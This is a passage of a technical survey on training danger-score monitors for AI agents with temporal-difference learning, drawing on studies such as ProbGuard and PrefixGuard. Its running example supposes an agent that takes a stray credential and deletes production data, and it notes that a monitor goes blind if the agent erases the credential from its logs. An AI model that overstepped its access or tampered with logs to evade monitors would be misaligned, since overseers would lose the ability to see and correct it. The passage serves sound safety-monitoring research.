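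A discount (γ) of 0.95 halves the score about every 13 or 14 steps. To keep the score for a certain harm at 0.5 or more from 100 steps away, γ has to be at least 0.993. Designers accept some distortion because a discount steadies the training. Sutton and Barto show that the worst error in an average *n*-step target is at most γ<sup>*n*</sup> times the worst error in the current estimates. With γ at 0.95 and *n* at 10, each round of targets therefore removes at least 40% of the worst error. With γ at 1, the bound shows only that the error doesn't grow. But Sutton proved that TD(0) estimates converge on average without a discount as long as every run eventually ends, so a monitor for single tickets can work without discounting.

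### What the estimates settle on

Suppose an operator goes through the same finite set of logs repeatedly and changes the values only after each full pass. TD(0) stops changing a state's value when the errors from all its logged visits add up to zero. At that point the value equals the average of the estimates that came next:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} \frac{N(s \to s')}{N(s)}\, V(s')$$

where *N*(*s* → *s′*) counts how often *s′* followed *s* in the logs, and *N*(*s*) counts all visits to *s*. This is the Bellman equation again, with logged frequencies in place of the true probabilities. Batch TD therefore gives exactly the values of the Markov model fitted to the logs, meaning a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. Monte Carlo learning instead settles on the average outcome of the runs that passed through each state.

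On all 10,000 maintenance runs, Monte Carlo learning and batch TD agree on 0.002 and 0.1. They can disagree about a state that appears only once or twice in the logs. Sutton and Barto give an example with eight short sequences. One goes from A to B and ends with 0. The other seven start at B, and six of them end with 1 and one with 0. Both methods value B at 6/8, or 0.75. Monte Carlo learning values A at 0 because the only sequence through A ended with 0, while batch TD values A at 0.75 because A led to B.

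The second answer is better if B is equally promising however one gets there. Sutton concedes that TD methods can do worse if B's promise depends on the route. For the maintenance agent, a credential found in a backup file may be more dangerous than one an administrator issued for the job. If so, a monitor that treats both as "holds a credential" will carry the wrong risk back to the steps before each. In return, TD can reduce sampling error, which comes from the chance of which runs happened to end badly.

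### Networks instead of tables

Two runs of a language-model agent almost never have the same text, so a table with one value per prefix would be of no use. The monitor has to compute its estimate from the prefix with a function, usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a set of weights *w*. The TD(0) update then changes the weights:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta_t\,\nabla_w V(h_t; w)$$

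The gradient ∇ gives the direction of change in the weights that raises the present estimate fastest. Shared weights let the monitor apply what it learned about one leaked password to another. But the same weights also produce the next estimate, which serves as the training target, so each update can move its own target. Training one estimate on another is called bootstrapping.

A standard example with a single weight shows how this can go wrong. The estimate is *w* at step A and 2*w* at the next step, B. The run always ends safely after B, so the correct value of *w* is 0. If *w* starts at 0.1, the target for A is 0.2, and raising *w* toward that target also raises the target. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update on A multiplies *w* by 1.1, so 50 updates on A alone raise it to 11.7, and further updates keep raising it. Each update on B, whose target is the safe outcome, multiplies *w*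 by 0.6. If the monitor trains on A and B equally often, as they occur in the runs, *w* shrinks by about a third each round and approaches 0.

The danger thus comes from training on a different mix of steps from the one in the agent's actual runs. Operators with few failures are tempted to do this so that the monitor sees more of the steps near a harm. A monitor whose output is restricted to the range from 0 to 1 can't give an estimate of 11.7, but its scores can still become very inaccurate.

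A target network is a second copy of the monitor that supplies the targets. The operator freezes its weights, trains the main network toward its estimates for perhaps a few thousand updates, and then copies the main network's new weights into it. The targets are computed with fixed weights between copies, which usually makes training much steadier, but the estimates can still diverge. If the monitor in the example trains only on A, a frozen target of 0.2 brings *w* to 0.2, the next copy raises the target to 0.4, and *w* continues to double with each copy.

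Another option is the residual-gradient method, which accounts for the moving target in the gradient. Sutton and Barto find it robust but slow, and liable to settle on the wrong values even when it converges. When the next step is random, the method also needs two independent continuations from the same point. An operator can get these by rewinding a simulation, but not from a production server's log.

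### Labels set by hand

An operator can avoid bootstrapping by deciding in advance how far back a harm should count. The simplest rule labels the last *k* steps before each harm as dangerous and all other steps as safe. Other rules let the label decay with distance from the harm, as in the target that Lin and colleagues use for DreamGuard. The operator then trains a model on these labels with ordinary supervised learning. A single harm is enough to label every step in the window.

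The window is weak because it measures distance in steps. With a window of five, if the agent deletes the data two steps after taking the credential, the routine steps just before it took the credential also count as dangerous. If the agent does forty steps of other work before deleting the data, taking the credential counts as safe. TD learning without a discount gives that step a value of 0.1 in both cases, as long as the monitor can still tell during those forty steps that the agent holds the credential.

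TD learning can predict harm within a fixed number of steps, but it needs a separate estimate for each horizon up to that number. Sutton illustrates this with forecasts of rain exactly seven days ahead. Monday's and Tuesday's seven-day forecasts concern different days, so one can't serve as the target for the other. The forecaster instead trains Monday's seven-day forecast toward Tuesday's six-day forecast, which concerns the same day. Likewise, a monitor predicting harm within *k* steps trains its *k*-step estimate toward the next step's (*k* − 1)-step estimate.

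### Intrinsic Fear

An early and influential kind of danger model used a window set by hand. In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Lipton, Kumar and colleagues tried to stop game-playing agents from repeating disasters they had already learned to avoid. The agents were deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate Q-values. As such an agent improves, disasters become rare in its training data, so the network forgets them and the agent begins to repeat them. The same could happen to a monitor that an operator keeps retraining on recent logs, in which harm has become rare.

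Their remedy, which they call intrinsic fear, adds a second network, the danger model. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the last *k* states before it go onto a list of danger states and the earlier states of that run go onto a list of safe states. They call *k* the fear radius. The danger model trains on batches drawn half from each list, with labels of 1 and 0. Its output *d*(*s′*) for the next state then lowers the target for the agent's own TD update:

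$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \beta\, d(s')$$

Here *Q* is the estimated total reward, *a′* ranges over the actions available at the next step, and β, the fear factor, sets the weight given to danger. If the danger model is accurate and the best strategy never comes within the fear radius of a catastrophe, that strategy receives no penalty and remains the best.

Lipton and colleagues tested the method in three games:

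- **Adventure Seeker**, which they designed for the purpose, rewards a player for standing high on a hill with a fatal drop just past the top. The ordinary agent quickly learned a near-optimal strategy but kept relapsing into walking off the edge. With a fear radius of 5, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs and never fell again.
- **Cart-Pole** is the balancing task from the SMARLA tests. The ordinary agent typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes, while some agents with intrinsic fear had a few hundred over millions of steps.
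- **Seaquest**, an Atari game in which each lost life counted as a catastrophe, gave a less clear result. Agents with intrinsic fear scored considerably higher but lost lives at about the same rate.

The results are averages of five training runs in the first two games and three in Seaquest, so they are only suggestive. A simpler remedy for forgetting, sampling past failures more often, did no better than the ordinary agent.

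The most useful finding for monitoring is that a danger model's score can rise too late if the fear radius, the number of steps before a catastrophe that are labelled dangerous, is too short. In early Cart-Pole tests with a shorter radius, the unsuccessful danger models gave scores above 0.5 for exactly the five moves before a catastrophe, when the agent could no longer save the pole. The more successful models often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5. Lipton and colleagues therefore widened the radius to 20, so that some states would be labelled both safe and dangerous and get intermediate scores. But early in training every run was shorter than 20 steps, which made every state a danger state, so they had to phase in the penalty over a million steps. TD learning produces graded scores without such tuning, because a state that sometimes leads to harm gets an intermediate value.

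The danger model's output also differs from the prefix risk, mainly because danger states make up half of every training batch. Suppose the maintenance agent's operator uses a radius of one step and adds the safe runs to the safe list as well. The danger list then holds 20 credential states, and the safe list holds 10,000 starts and 180 credential states. Credential states make up all of the danger half of a batch and 1.8% of the safe half, so a perfectly trained model would score them at 1/1.018, or 0.98, although their actual risk is 0.1. The model would still rank the two states correctly, and an operator who knows the sampling rates can convert the scores back.

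Lipton and colleagues expect their method to suit problems where only some states are close to a catastrophe. A car, for example, can't hit anyone in the next second unless somebody is nearby. They warn that the method might fail where a single action from any state can cause a catastrophe with high probability. An agent with administrator rights throughout its work comes close to that case, since it can delete a database with one command at any moment, and the steps just before may look ordinary.

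## Why temporal-difference learning can need fewer failures

Averages are unreliable when failures are few. Two recorded deletions, for example, are weak evidence about the risk of a task type. TD learning can sometimes strengthen that evidence with deletions from other task types, which gives an operator a reason to prefer it to Monte Carlo learning even though it can take more computing.

### One task type with two deletions

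Suppose the maintenance agent's operator wants to know the risk at the start of one task type, such as renewing certificates. Monte Carlo learning divides the number of deletions by the 1,000 logged runs of that type. The expected number of deletions is 2, but 0, 1, 3 or 4 would be unsurprising. If the true risk is *p* and there are *N* runs, the typical error as a share of *p* is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

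With *p* at 0.002 and *N* at 1,000, this is about 71%. About one in seven task types has no logged deletions, and Monte Carlo learning estimates their risk as 0.

More runs reduce the error, but slowly. A relative error of about 10% requires about 100 failures, and the maintenance agent would need 50,000 runs of a single task type to produce that many. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a robot controller that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 trials, so 100 failures would take about 280,000 trials on average.

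Batch TD estimates the same risk as a product of two shares:

$$\hat V(\text{start}) = \frac{\text{runs of this type with the credential}}{\text{runs of this type}} \times \frac{\text{deletions after the credential, all types}}{\text{runs with the credential, all types}}$$

The expected counts give 20/1,000 × 20/200, or 0.002. One can write the Monte Carlo estimate as a product too, but its second share uses only this task type, with 2 deletions in 20 runs. When two independent estimates are multiplied, their squared relative errors approximately add up:

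| Squared relative error | Monte Carlo | TD |
|---|---|---|
| How often this task type leads to the credential | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| How often the credential leads to deletion | 0.450 | 0.045 |
| Total | 0.499 | 0.094 |
| Typical relative error | 71% | 31% |

Monte Carlo learning would need about 5,300 runs of this task type to do as well as TD does with 1,000. TD is also very unlikely to estimate the risk as 0, since that would happen only if no run of this task type in the log reached the credential, or if the log contained no deletion in any task type. But even with hundreds of task types, TD's error couldn't fall much below 22%, because only runs of this type can be used to estimate how often it leads to the credential.

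The gain is also limited to the steps before the credential. For the credential itself, Monte Carlo learning averages the same 200 runs as TD and gets the same estimate, 0.1. In this example, TD doesn't help an operator who only wants an alarm at that point. It helps with earlier decisions, such as which task types need closer supervision from the start.

### Pooling

*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) illustrates the same effect with an online shop that tests 100 page designs. Few visitors click through to the checkout, and few of those buy anything. TD estimates the sales rate at the checkout from the visitors to all 100 designs, and values each design at that rate times the design's own click-through rate. The stray credential plays the same role as the checkout.

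They prove a formula for the size of the gain. As the number of runs grows, the ratio of the two methods' mean squared errors at a state *s* approaches

$$\frac{\text{error of TD}}{\text{error of Monte Carlo}} \to \sum_{s'} \mu_s(s')\, C(s, s')$$

Here *C*(*s*, *s′*) is the share of visits to *s′* that come after a visit to *s*. A small share means most of the evidence about *s′* comes from runs that never passed through *s*. The weight μ is large for states that runs from *s* visit often and whose next step is hard to predict. In the running example, the start has a weight of 0.098 and a share of 1, and the credential has a weight of 0.902 and a share of 0.1. The weighted sum of the shares is 0.188, so TD's squared error is 5.3 times smaller, as in the table.

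The gain disappears when runs share no states. Suppose the monitor treats "holds a credential while renewing certificates" and "holds a credential while freeing disk space" as separate states. TD then estimates 20/1,000 × 2/20 = 2/1,000, the same as Monte Carlo learning. Cheikhi and Russo note that the same happens in the shop if the checkout state records which page the visitor came from. They also simulated runs of 20 steps that followed separate paths before merging. The later the paths merged, the less TD gained, and the two methods gave identical estimates when the paths merged only at the end.

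TD's advantage over Monte Carlo learning is larger when comparing the danger of two states than when estimating the danger of one. Cheikhi and Russo simulated a process of 120 steps with five possible states at each. TD's squared error was about 5 times smaller than Monte Carlo's for the value of a state and up to 100 times smaller for the difference between two states. TD calculates both values from the same estimates for the states they lead to, so errors in those estimates largely cancel. For two equally dangerous maintenance tasks, the typical error in the difference in risk is 0.002 with Monte Carlo learning, which is as large as the risk of either task, and about 0.0006 with TD.

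These results assume a finite set of states, a separate estimate for each state, and a future that depends only on the present state. The formula is exact only in the limit of many runs, but it closely matched the errors in simulations, some with as few as 200 runs.

### Harms that take many steps

Pooling improves the running example by a fixed factor of about five. The saving can be much larger for a harm that takes a long series of unlikely steps. Suppose a harm requires five mishaps in a row, each with a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, so that it occurs in 1 run in 100,000. If the operator can put the agent into each of the five stages 1,000 times and watch one step each time, the product of the five observed frequencies has a relative error of about 21%. That takes 5,000 recorded steps, none of which belongs to a complete path to harm. Monte Carlo learning would need about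 2.2 million full runs for the same accuracy.

Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider a process with *n* states and a log of *M* short fragments, each of which may be a single step. For large *M*, the squared relative error of batch TD is about *v*/*M*, and for a risk like the one here

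$$v \le K n^3$$

where *K* doesn't depend on *n*. Doubling the number of states therefore requires at most eight times as much data for the same accuracy. The corresponding figure for Monte Carlo learning can grow exponentially with *n*.

The proof needs three conditions:

- Fragments start in every state reasonably often, with a probability of at least α/*n* for some fixed α.
- A path leads from every state to every other, using only steps with a probability of at least *c*, and *c* doesn't shrink as *n* grows.
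- Long jumps are very unlikely. If two states are *d* such steps apart, the chance of jumping between them falls at least as fast as e<sup>−β*d*²</sup>.

The maintenance agent doesn't meet the condition about paths, because a run that has obtained the credential never returns to the start. Even where all three conditions hold, cubic growth can still require an unmanageable amount of data, because *K* contains the factor e<sup>(ln *c*)²/β</sup>. With β at 1, lowering *c* from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this factor from about 200 to more than a billion. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so the actual error may be far smaller.

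In Cheng and Weare's experiments, a walker moves along a line of *n* = 20, 40 or 80 positions and tends to linger at the two ends and in the middle. The task is to estimate the chance that it reaches the far end before the near end. This is a prefix risk if the far end counts as harm and the near end as a safe finish. The chance shrinks exponentially with the length of the line for a walker that starts beside the near end. Cheng and Weare recorded 10*n*³ single steps, or 80,000 for the shortest line and 5.12 million for the longest, with starting positions spread evenly. The quantity *v* grew more slowly than *n*³ for TD and exponentially for Monte Carlo learning. Estimates of how long the walker takes to reach either end showed the same pattern.

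A later step can be a better training target than the next one. Cheng and Weare also tried a line of 40 positions on which the walker moved only a fifth as often, so one step usually changed nothing. The error was smallest with a lag of about 30 steps between each estimate and its target. A much longer lag would lose the advantage over Monte Carlo learning. A lag of more than one step may also suit an agent that spends many steps reading files between important actions, because one step usually changes little.

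### Where the data start

The experimental results so far depend on evenly spread starting positions. When Cheng and Weare instead drew starting positions from where the walker spends its time in ordinary operation, TD's relative variance grew exponentially too. With 80 positions, the data usually did not determine an estimate.

Deployment logs are collected in this second way, since they contain each state as often as the agent visits it. In the example with five mishaps, 5,000 ordinary runs would reach the five stages about 5,000, 500, 50, 5 and 0.5 times. TD would then have almost no data for estimating the probability of the last mishap, even if its estimates for the earlier ones were accurate. Ordinary logs work in the running example only because ten task types all contribute visits to the credential.

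Cheng and Weare used independent fragments, and they caution that fragments cut from one long run might give somewhat different results. Still, an operator with long, rare paths to harm probably needs some runs that begin close to danger. The operator could, for example, restart the agent from saved late prefixes in a copy of the system. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* uses a related approach to measure failure rates. It samples dangerous situations more often, then weights each result to correct for the oversampling.

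### Deaths in intensive care

Patients, like agents, rarely repeat a state exactly, so a monitor needs a neural network to recognise which states are alike. Frost, Li and Harris (2024), in *Robust Real-Time Mortality Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit*, tested whether TD still helps under these conditions. They used data from about 65,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in the United States, holding back a tenth of the patients for testing and training on the rest. A second test used about 21,000 patients from University Hospital Salzburg in Austria, none of whom were in the training data. Patients died in hospital after 11.9% of intensive-care admissions in the American data and 7.8% in Salzburg.

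Every new measurement, such as a blood test, counted as a state. The network read up to 396 earlier measurements from the previous seven days, along with the patient's age, sex and weight. The TD version trained each estimate toward the network's own estimate at the first measurement at least 24 hours later. If no measurement followed in the next day's window, the target was whether the patient died within 28 days. Frost and colleagues tried delays from 4 to 120 hours and chose 24, much as Cheng and Weare chose a lag in their experiments. For comparison, Frost and colleagues trained the same network directly on death within 1, 3, 7, 14 or 28 days.

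The table compares the AUC of the TD model with that of the best directly trained model for each period:

| Death within | US hospital: best direct | US hospital: TD | Salzburg: best direct | Salzburg: TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.901 | 0.874 | 0.871 | 0.865 |
| 3 days | 0.844 | 0.841 | 0.799 | 0.823 |
| 7 days | 0.821 | 0.832 | 0.741 | 0.797 |
| 14 days | 0.809 | 0.838 | 0.712 | 0.792 |
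| 28 days | 0.801 | 0.839 | 0.692 | 0.788 |

TD predicted less accurately than the directly trained models at one day in both hospitals, when the outcome is so close that there is little noise for TD to remove. Its advantage grew with the length of the forecast and was largest in Salzburg. Frost and colleagues' explanation is that the directly trained models fit the noise in distant outcomes, and what they learned from that noise didn't carry over to another hospital.

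This is good evidence that TD can work with states that never repeat exactly, but it is weaker evidence about rare harm, because the American records contain more than 11,000 deaths in hospital and Frost and colleagues leave the effect of smaller datasets to future work. AUC also measures only how well a model ranks patients, so the predicted probabilities could still be wrong. The comparison also involves more than TD versus Monte Carlo learning, because the direct models predicted death within a fixed time of each measurement, while the TD model learned from what happened after the end of the stay.

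### Robots that often fail

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues provide a closer comparison in their work on robot calibration. Their method, TDQC, trains a small network *f* to predict whether a robot will complete its task. For a run of *T* steps with outcome *Y*, it minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big(f(h_t) - f^-(h_{t+1})\big)^2 + \big(f(h_T) - Y\big)^2$$

where *f*⁻ is the target network. The Monte Carlo alternative comes from an earlier system called SAFE.

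Four models controlled the robots, turning camera images and written instructions into movements. Ten long household tasks ran in the LIBERO simulator, and two real robot arms, a WidowX and a Franka, lifted and placed objects. The results below are for tasks that the monitor hadn't seen in training, averaged over 21 splits of the tasks. Both versions use a recurrent network that takes the robot model's internal activity as input. The "constant" column is the Brier score from always forecasting the overall failure rate, calculated here from the reported success rates.

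| Robot model and setting | Failure rate | Brier: constant | Brier: SAFE | Brier: TDQC | AUC: SAFE | AUC: TDQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 48% | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 54% | 0.248 | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 9% | 0.085 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO | 40% | 0.240 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| π₀-FAST, Franka | 50% | 0.250 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
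| π₀, LIBERO | 18% | 0.146 | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

TDQC has the better Brier score in five of the six settings but the better AUC in only three. Some of the Brier advantage may come from tuning, because Francis-Meretzki and colleagues chose TDQC's hyperparameters for the lowest Brier score but those of the SAFE monitors for the highest AUC.

TD's effect also depended on the type of network. In recurrent networks that saw only the robot's action probabilities, TD improved both measures in all five settings where those probabilities were available. In networks with no memory of earlier steps, TD lowered the AUC in all six settings compared with ordinary training toward the outcome. This could be because a network without memory is more likely to merge states that have different histories, but the experiments didn't test this.

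These experiments don't show whether TD needs fewer failures when failures are rare. Failure rates ranged from 9% to 54%, and a failure meant only that the robot didn't complete its task. The setting with the fewest failures, UniVLA, was also the only one where TDQC's Brier score was worse than the constant forecast's. This may be because training gave extra weight to the less common outcome, which tends to inflate forecasts of failure when failures are uncommon.

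TD doesn't always do better when the outcome comes late and only as a yes or no. *Honesty is the Best Policy ... or is it?* (2026) trained a network to predict which service a customer's order would eventually receive. The only feedback came at the time of allocation. TD performed poorly, and the paper replaced it with a Monte Carlo method because that method bases each update on an observed outcome.

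### What the argument depends on

The argument that temporal-difference learning can need fewer failures depends on four premises: harmful runs from different tasks pass through shared states, the monitor recognises those states, the logs come from the agent being monitored, and those logs show the runs passing through the shared states. If all four hold, a harmful deletion in one type of task improves the monitor's early estimates for the others.

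The task types in the running example share a state by design. An agent with administrator rights throughout might instead go straight from ordinary work to deletion, and the relative error for each task type would then return to 71%. An operator can test for shared states by counting how many task types lead to each state that often comes before harm, because a state reached by only one task type provides no data to pool across types.

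**Recognition.** A monitor that separates states too finely loses the benefit of TD, but one that merges states with different risks gets wrong answers. Suppose certificate renewal is unusually dangerous, and half of its runs with a stray credential end in deletion. The total is still 20 deletions in 200 such runs, so the pooled risk remains 0.1, and the other nine types must average about 0.056. If the monitor treats all credentials alike, the estimates at the start are as follows:

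| Task type | True risk at the start | TD estimate with unlimited logs | Monte Carlo estimate with 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate renewal | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.010, give or take 0.003 |
| Average of the other nine | 0.0011 | 0.002 | 0.0011, give or take 0.0011 for a single type |

Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the risk of certificate renewal at a fifth of its true value, and more logs only make its estimates cluster more tightly around that wrong value. Monte Carlo learning gives noisy estimates that are correct on average.

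Whether merging is worthwhile therefore depends on how much the risks differ and how much data there is. With the logs in the example, TD gives a smaller typical error than Monte Carlo learning for a task type whose true risk after the credential is between about 0.06 and 0.19. With ten times as many logs, this range narrows to about 0.08 to 0.12, because the random error of Monte Carlo learning shrinks while the error from merging stays the same. The case for merging is strongest when failures are scarce, but an operator then also has the least evidence that the merged states are alike.

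A large mismatch like this one should still be easy to notice. The pooled estimate predicts 2 deletions in the 20 certificate runs with a credential, and the operator would find about 10. If the risk were 0.1, the chance of 10 or more deletions would be below 1 in 100,000. The operator could then give certificate renewal its own credential state. If the true risk were 0.2, the operator would expect 4 deletions, but a risk of 0.1 produces at least that many about 13% of the time.

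A neural network implicitly learns which states to treat as alike, and what it learns may not carry over to a new setting. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a monitor on runs of OpenVLA, a robot control model, in the LIBERO simulator, then tested it on runs of OpenVLA controlling the WidowX arm. The monitor's AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.73 for a monitor trained on WidowX runs.

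**The same agent.** An update to the agent can change either share in the TD estimate.

TD can pool deletions across task types only if the log shows that the agent obtained the credential. If the logger misses half of these events at random, half of the deletions seem to come straight from the start of a run, and the relative error rises from 31% to about 54%. Selective gaps are worse. If the agent erases the credential from the log in the 20 runs that end in deletion, all 180 credentials left in the log come from safe runs, and the monitor assigns no risk to a stray credential.

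## Danger scores for language-model agents

A language-model agent's state is its whole record so far, including every message, tool call and tool output. The record grows at each step, and similar dangers can look very different in it. The maintenance agent might find an administrator's password in a backup file in one run and an access key in an error message in another. The danger is much the same, but the two records may have almost no sentences in common. A command that deletes production snapshots, meanwhile, may differ by a single word from a less dangerous one that deletes staging snapshots. A monitor has to compress the record so that the password and the access key look similar but staging and production remain distinct. TD learning can pool evidence only between runs that are similar in this compressed form.

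### States written by hand

The most direct solution is to let an expert choose what the monitor tracks. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor whose state is a set of yes-or-no answers. For an agent that does household chores, the questions might be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for longer than a set time. Three questions give at most eight states, and the monitor ignores everything else in the record. The expert also marks the unsafe states and rules out impossible transitions between states, such as a crashed car reaching its destination.

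ProbGuard then counts how often the agent moved between states in recorded runs. If it left state *i* *n*<sub>i</sub> times, *n*<sub>ij</sub> of them for state *j*, and *k*<sub>i</sub> next states are possible, the estimated chance of a move is

$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}$$

The added counts give a nonzero probability to possible moves that no recorded run made. The monitor uses these estimates to calculate the probability *V* of ever reaching an unsafe state. It raises an alarm when the probability of staying safe, 1 − *V*, falls below a threshold θ.

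ProbGuard predicts harm with a method close to temporal-difference (TD) learning. Without the added counts, its risks would equal the values to which batch TD converges, because both solve the Bellman equation for the Markov model fitted to the logs. An operator who fitted one model to all ten maintenance tasks would therefore pool their deletions. Wang and colleagues fit a separate model to each task, so their tests don't benefit from pooling.

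The experiments used 30 recorded runs per task, which was workable because unsafe behaviour was common. A household agent running on GPT-4o-mini broke a safety rule in 40.6% of its runs without a monitor. Thirty runs of the maintenance agent would contain no stray credential 55% of the time and no deletion 94% of the time. The estimated risk would then depend mainly on the added counts. If all 30 runs ended safely and the operator had listed immediate deletion as one of three possible first moves, the formula would give that move a probability of 1/33, or 3%, which is 15 times the true risk of a deletion at any point in a run.

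Wang and colleagues also calculate that a formal guarantee, keeping the error in the probability below 0.1 with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household models, depending on the task. Such a guarantee would not help the maintenance agent's operator much, since an error of 0.1 is 50 times the risk at the start of a run.

When ProbGuard stopped the household agent whenever the estimated risk exceeded 10%, unsafe runs fell from 40.6% to 2.6%, but completed tasks fell from 59% to 10%. Many tasks probably began above that threshold and were stopped almost at once. Another version added a warning to the agent's instructions instead of stopping it, which left 14% of runs unsafe and 48% of tasks completed.

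The warning times come from a second test, on a simulated self-driving car whose software contains no language model. In all seven scenarios that ended in a collision or traffic violation, ProbGuard gave a warning first. With θ at 0.3, average warning times ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, and no safe run set off an alarm. With θ at 0.7, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but every safe scenario also set off an alarm. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raises an alarm only when the estimated risk exceeds 70%, so on the maintenance agent it would miss the credential and raise an alarm only at the deletion.

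The method assumes that the current state includes everything in the history that affects the risk. A state that recorded only "stove on, agent out of the kitchen" would be given the same risk after one minute as after nine, so the expert has to add a question about elapsed time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't cover errors caused by a missing distinction. An expert can foresee the danger of an unattended stove, but would find it much harder to list in advance every condition in which an agent with server access could do damage.

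### Event types learned from outcomes

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, learn the categories from data instead. Their monitor predicts task failure rather than harm.

A parser first splits each step into fields such as the tool, its arguments and its result. The monitor turns the words in these fields into 4,096 weighted word counts and uses them to calculate how well the step fits each of 16 event types (32 for command-line tasks). Training shapes these types to predict failure, so nobody defines them beforehand. A recurrent network then reads the events in order and gives a danger score after each step. It carries forward only 16 or 32 numbers, however long the record becomes.

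For a run whose last step is *T*, the training target at step *t* is

$$p_t^H = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the run fails and } T - t \le H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *H* is the warning horizon. With *H* at 3, the last four prefixes of a failed run, including the complete run, get a 1. With no limit on *H*, every prefix of a failed run gets a 1. Huang and colleagues train a separate monitor for each horizon.

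The evaluation used about 62,000 runs from four benchmarks: WebArena (websites), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (assorted tasks) and TerminalBench (command line). Each alarm threshold was set to target false alarms on 10% of successful runs. In the table, "guessing" is the share of prefixes with a target of 1. The lead is the average share of a failed run's steps that remain at the first alarm, counting missed failures as 0.

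| Benchmark | Horizon | AUPRC: guessing | AUPRC: best baseline | AUPRC: PrefixGuard | Recall | False-alarm rate | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 steps | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 51% | 7% | 4% |
| WebArena | No limit | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 3 steps | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 100% | 12% | 17% |
| τ²-Bench | No limit | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 88% | 11% | 55% |
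| SkillsBench | 3 steps | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 74% | 9% | 6% |
| SkillsBench | No limit | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 3 steps | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 96% | 10% | 22% |
| TerminalBench | No limit | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 88% | 11% | 62% |

PrefixGuard had a higher AUPRC than every baseline at all 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon that Huang and colleagues tried. The strongest baseline was a recurrent network that read only the name of each tool and whether the call succeeded. With a three-step horizon, this network caught more failures than PrefixGuard on SkillsBench and TerminalBench, but its average lead was about 2% or less.

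Huang and colleagues also asked a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to estimate the three-step probability without any training. It did far worse, with an AUPRC of 0.45 on WebArena and 0.08 on SkillsBench, where the score was slightly worse than guessing. The task was hard, though, because the model had to judge whether the run would end within three steps without any examples of when these agents stop.

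PrefixGuard gives little early warning on WebArena despite its high AUPRC there. The three-step monitor flags only about half of the failed runs before they end, and when it does, an average of 7% of the steps remain, or about one step in a run of 15. AUPRC doesn't reveal this because it is calculated over every prefix, including the complete run, so recognising a failure that has already happened can raise the score. Removing the limit on the horizon raises the average share of steps remaining to 40%, but a third of the failed runs still end without an alarm.

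### The observability ceiling

Part of this shortfall may be unavoidable for any monitor. If two runs look the same so far and only one will fail, no monitor can tell them apart from the record. The observability ceiling is the best performance a monitor can achieve from the visible prefix.

When the maintenance agent finds the credential, even a perfect monitor can only give all 200 such runs the same score, 0.1. This limits its AUPRC at that step to 0.10, no better than that of the crude credential alarm. The ceiling also depends on what the operator logs. If the log omits file contents and nothing else reveals the credential, the monitor can't distinguish these runs from the other 9,800, and the ceiling at that step drops to 0.002.

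With a short horizon, the score also reflects uncertainty about when the agent will stop. Suppose a run is certain to fail, and the agent gives up after each step with probability 0.1. The chance that the run ends within three steps is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so the correct three-step score is about 0.27 even though failure is certain.

A low AUPRC can mean either that the monitor is poor or that the prefix is uninformative. Checking whether quite different monitors level off at the same score helps to distinguish the two. Huang and colleagues compared PrefixGuard with a simpler network that averages word counts over the whole prefix and ignores the order of the steps. The simpler network did at least as well at 15 of the 24 combinations. On WebArena with no limit on the horizon, the two were almost equal, at 0.951 and 0.953. Both may be near the ceiling, but they use the same word counts,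 so any information lost in making those counts would limit both.

High scores can also be misleading, because a monitor could do well partly by recognising which tasks usually fail, before the agent has done anything wrong. Every task in the test runs also occurs in the training runs, and TerminalBench has nearly 400 runs per task. Huang and colleagues say they have not measured performance on new tasks or new agents.

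### Failed tasks and broken rules

PrefixGuard's data also show directly how far task failure differs from misbehaviour. Huang and colleagues checked 359 runs of a retail customer-service agent against five rules, such as sending refunds only to the original payment method or the owner's gift card. Forty runs broke at least one rule, and 21 of those counted as task successes. A monitor that predicted task failure perfectly would have missed all 21. In five of them, the shop's software never rejected the forbidden request, so no rejection appeared in the log.

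For this check they used a second model built from the same event types. It is a finite-state machine, a small diagram of states through which each run traces a path, and it groups prefixes with similar failure rates. Two groups with *n*<sub>u</sub> and *n*<sub>v</sub> recorded prefixes may merge if their failure rates differ by no more than

$$1.36\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_v}}\right)$$

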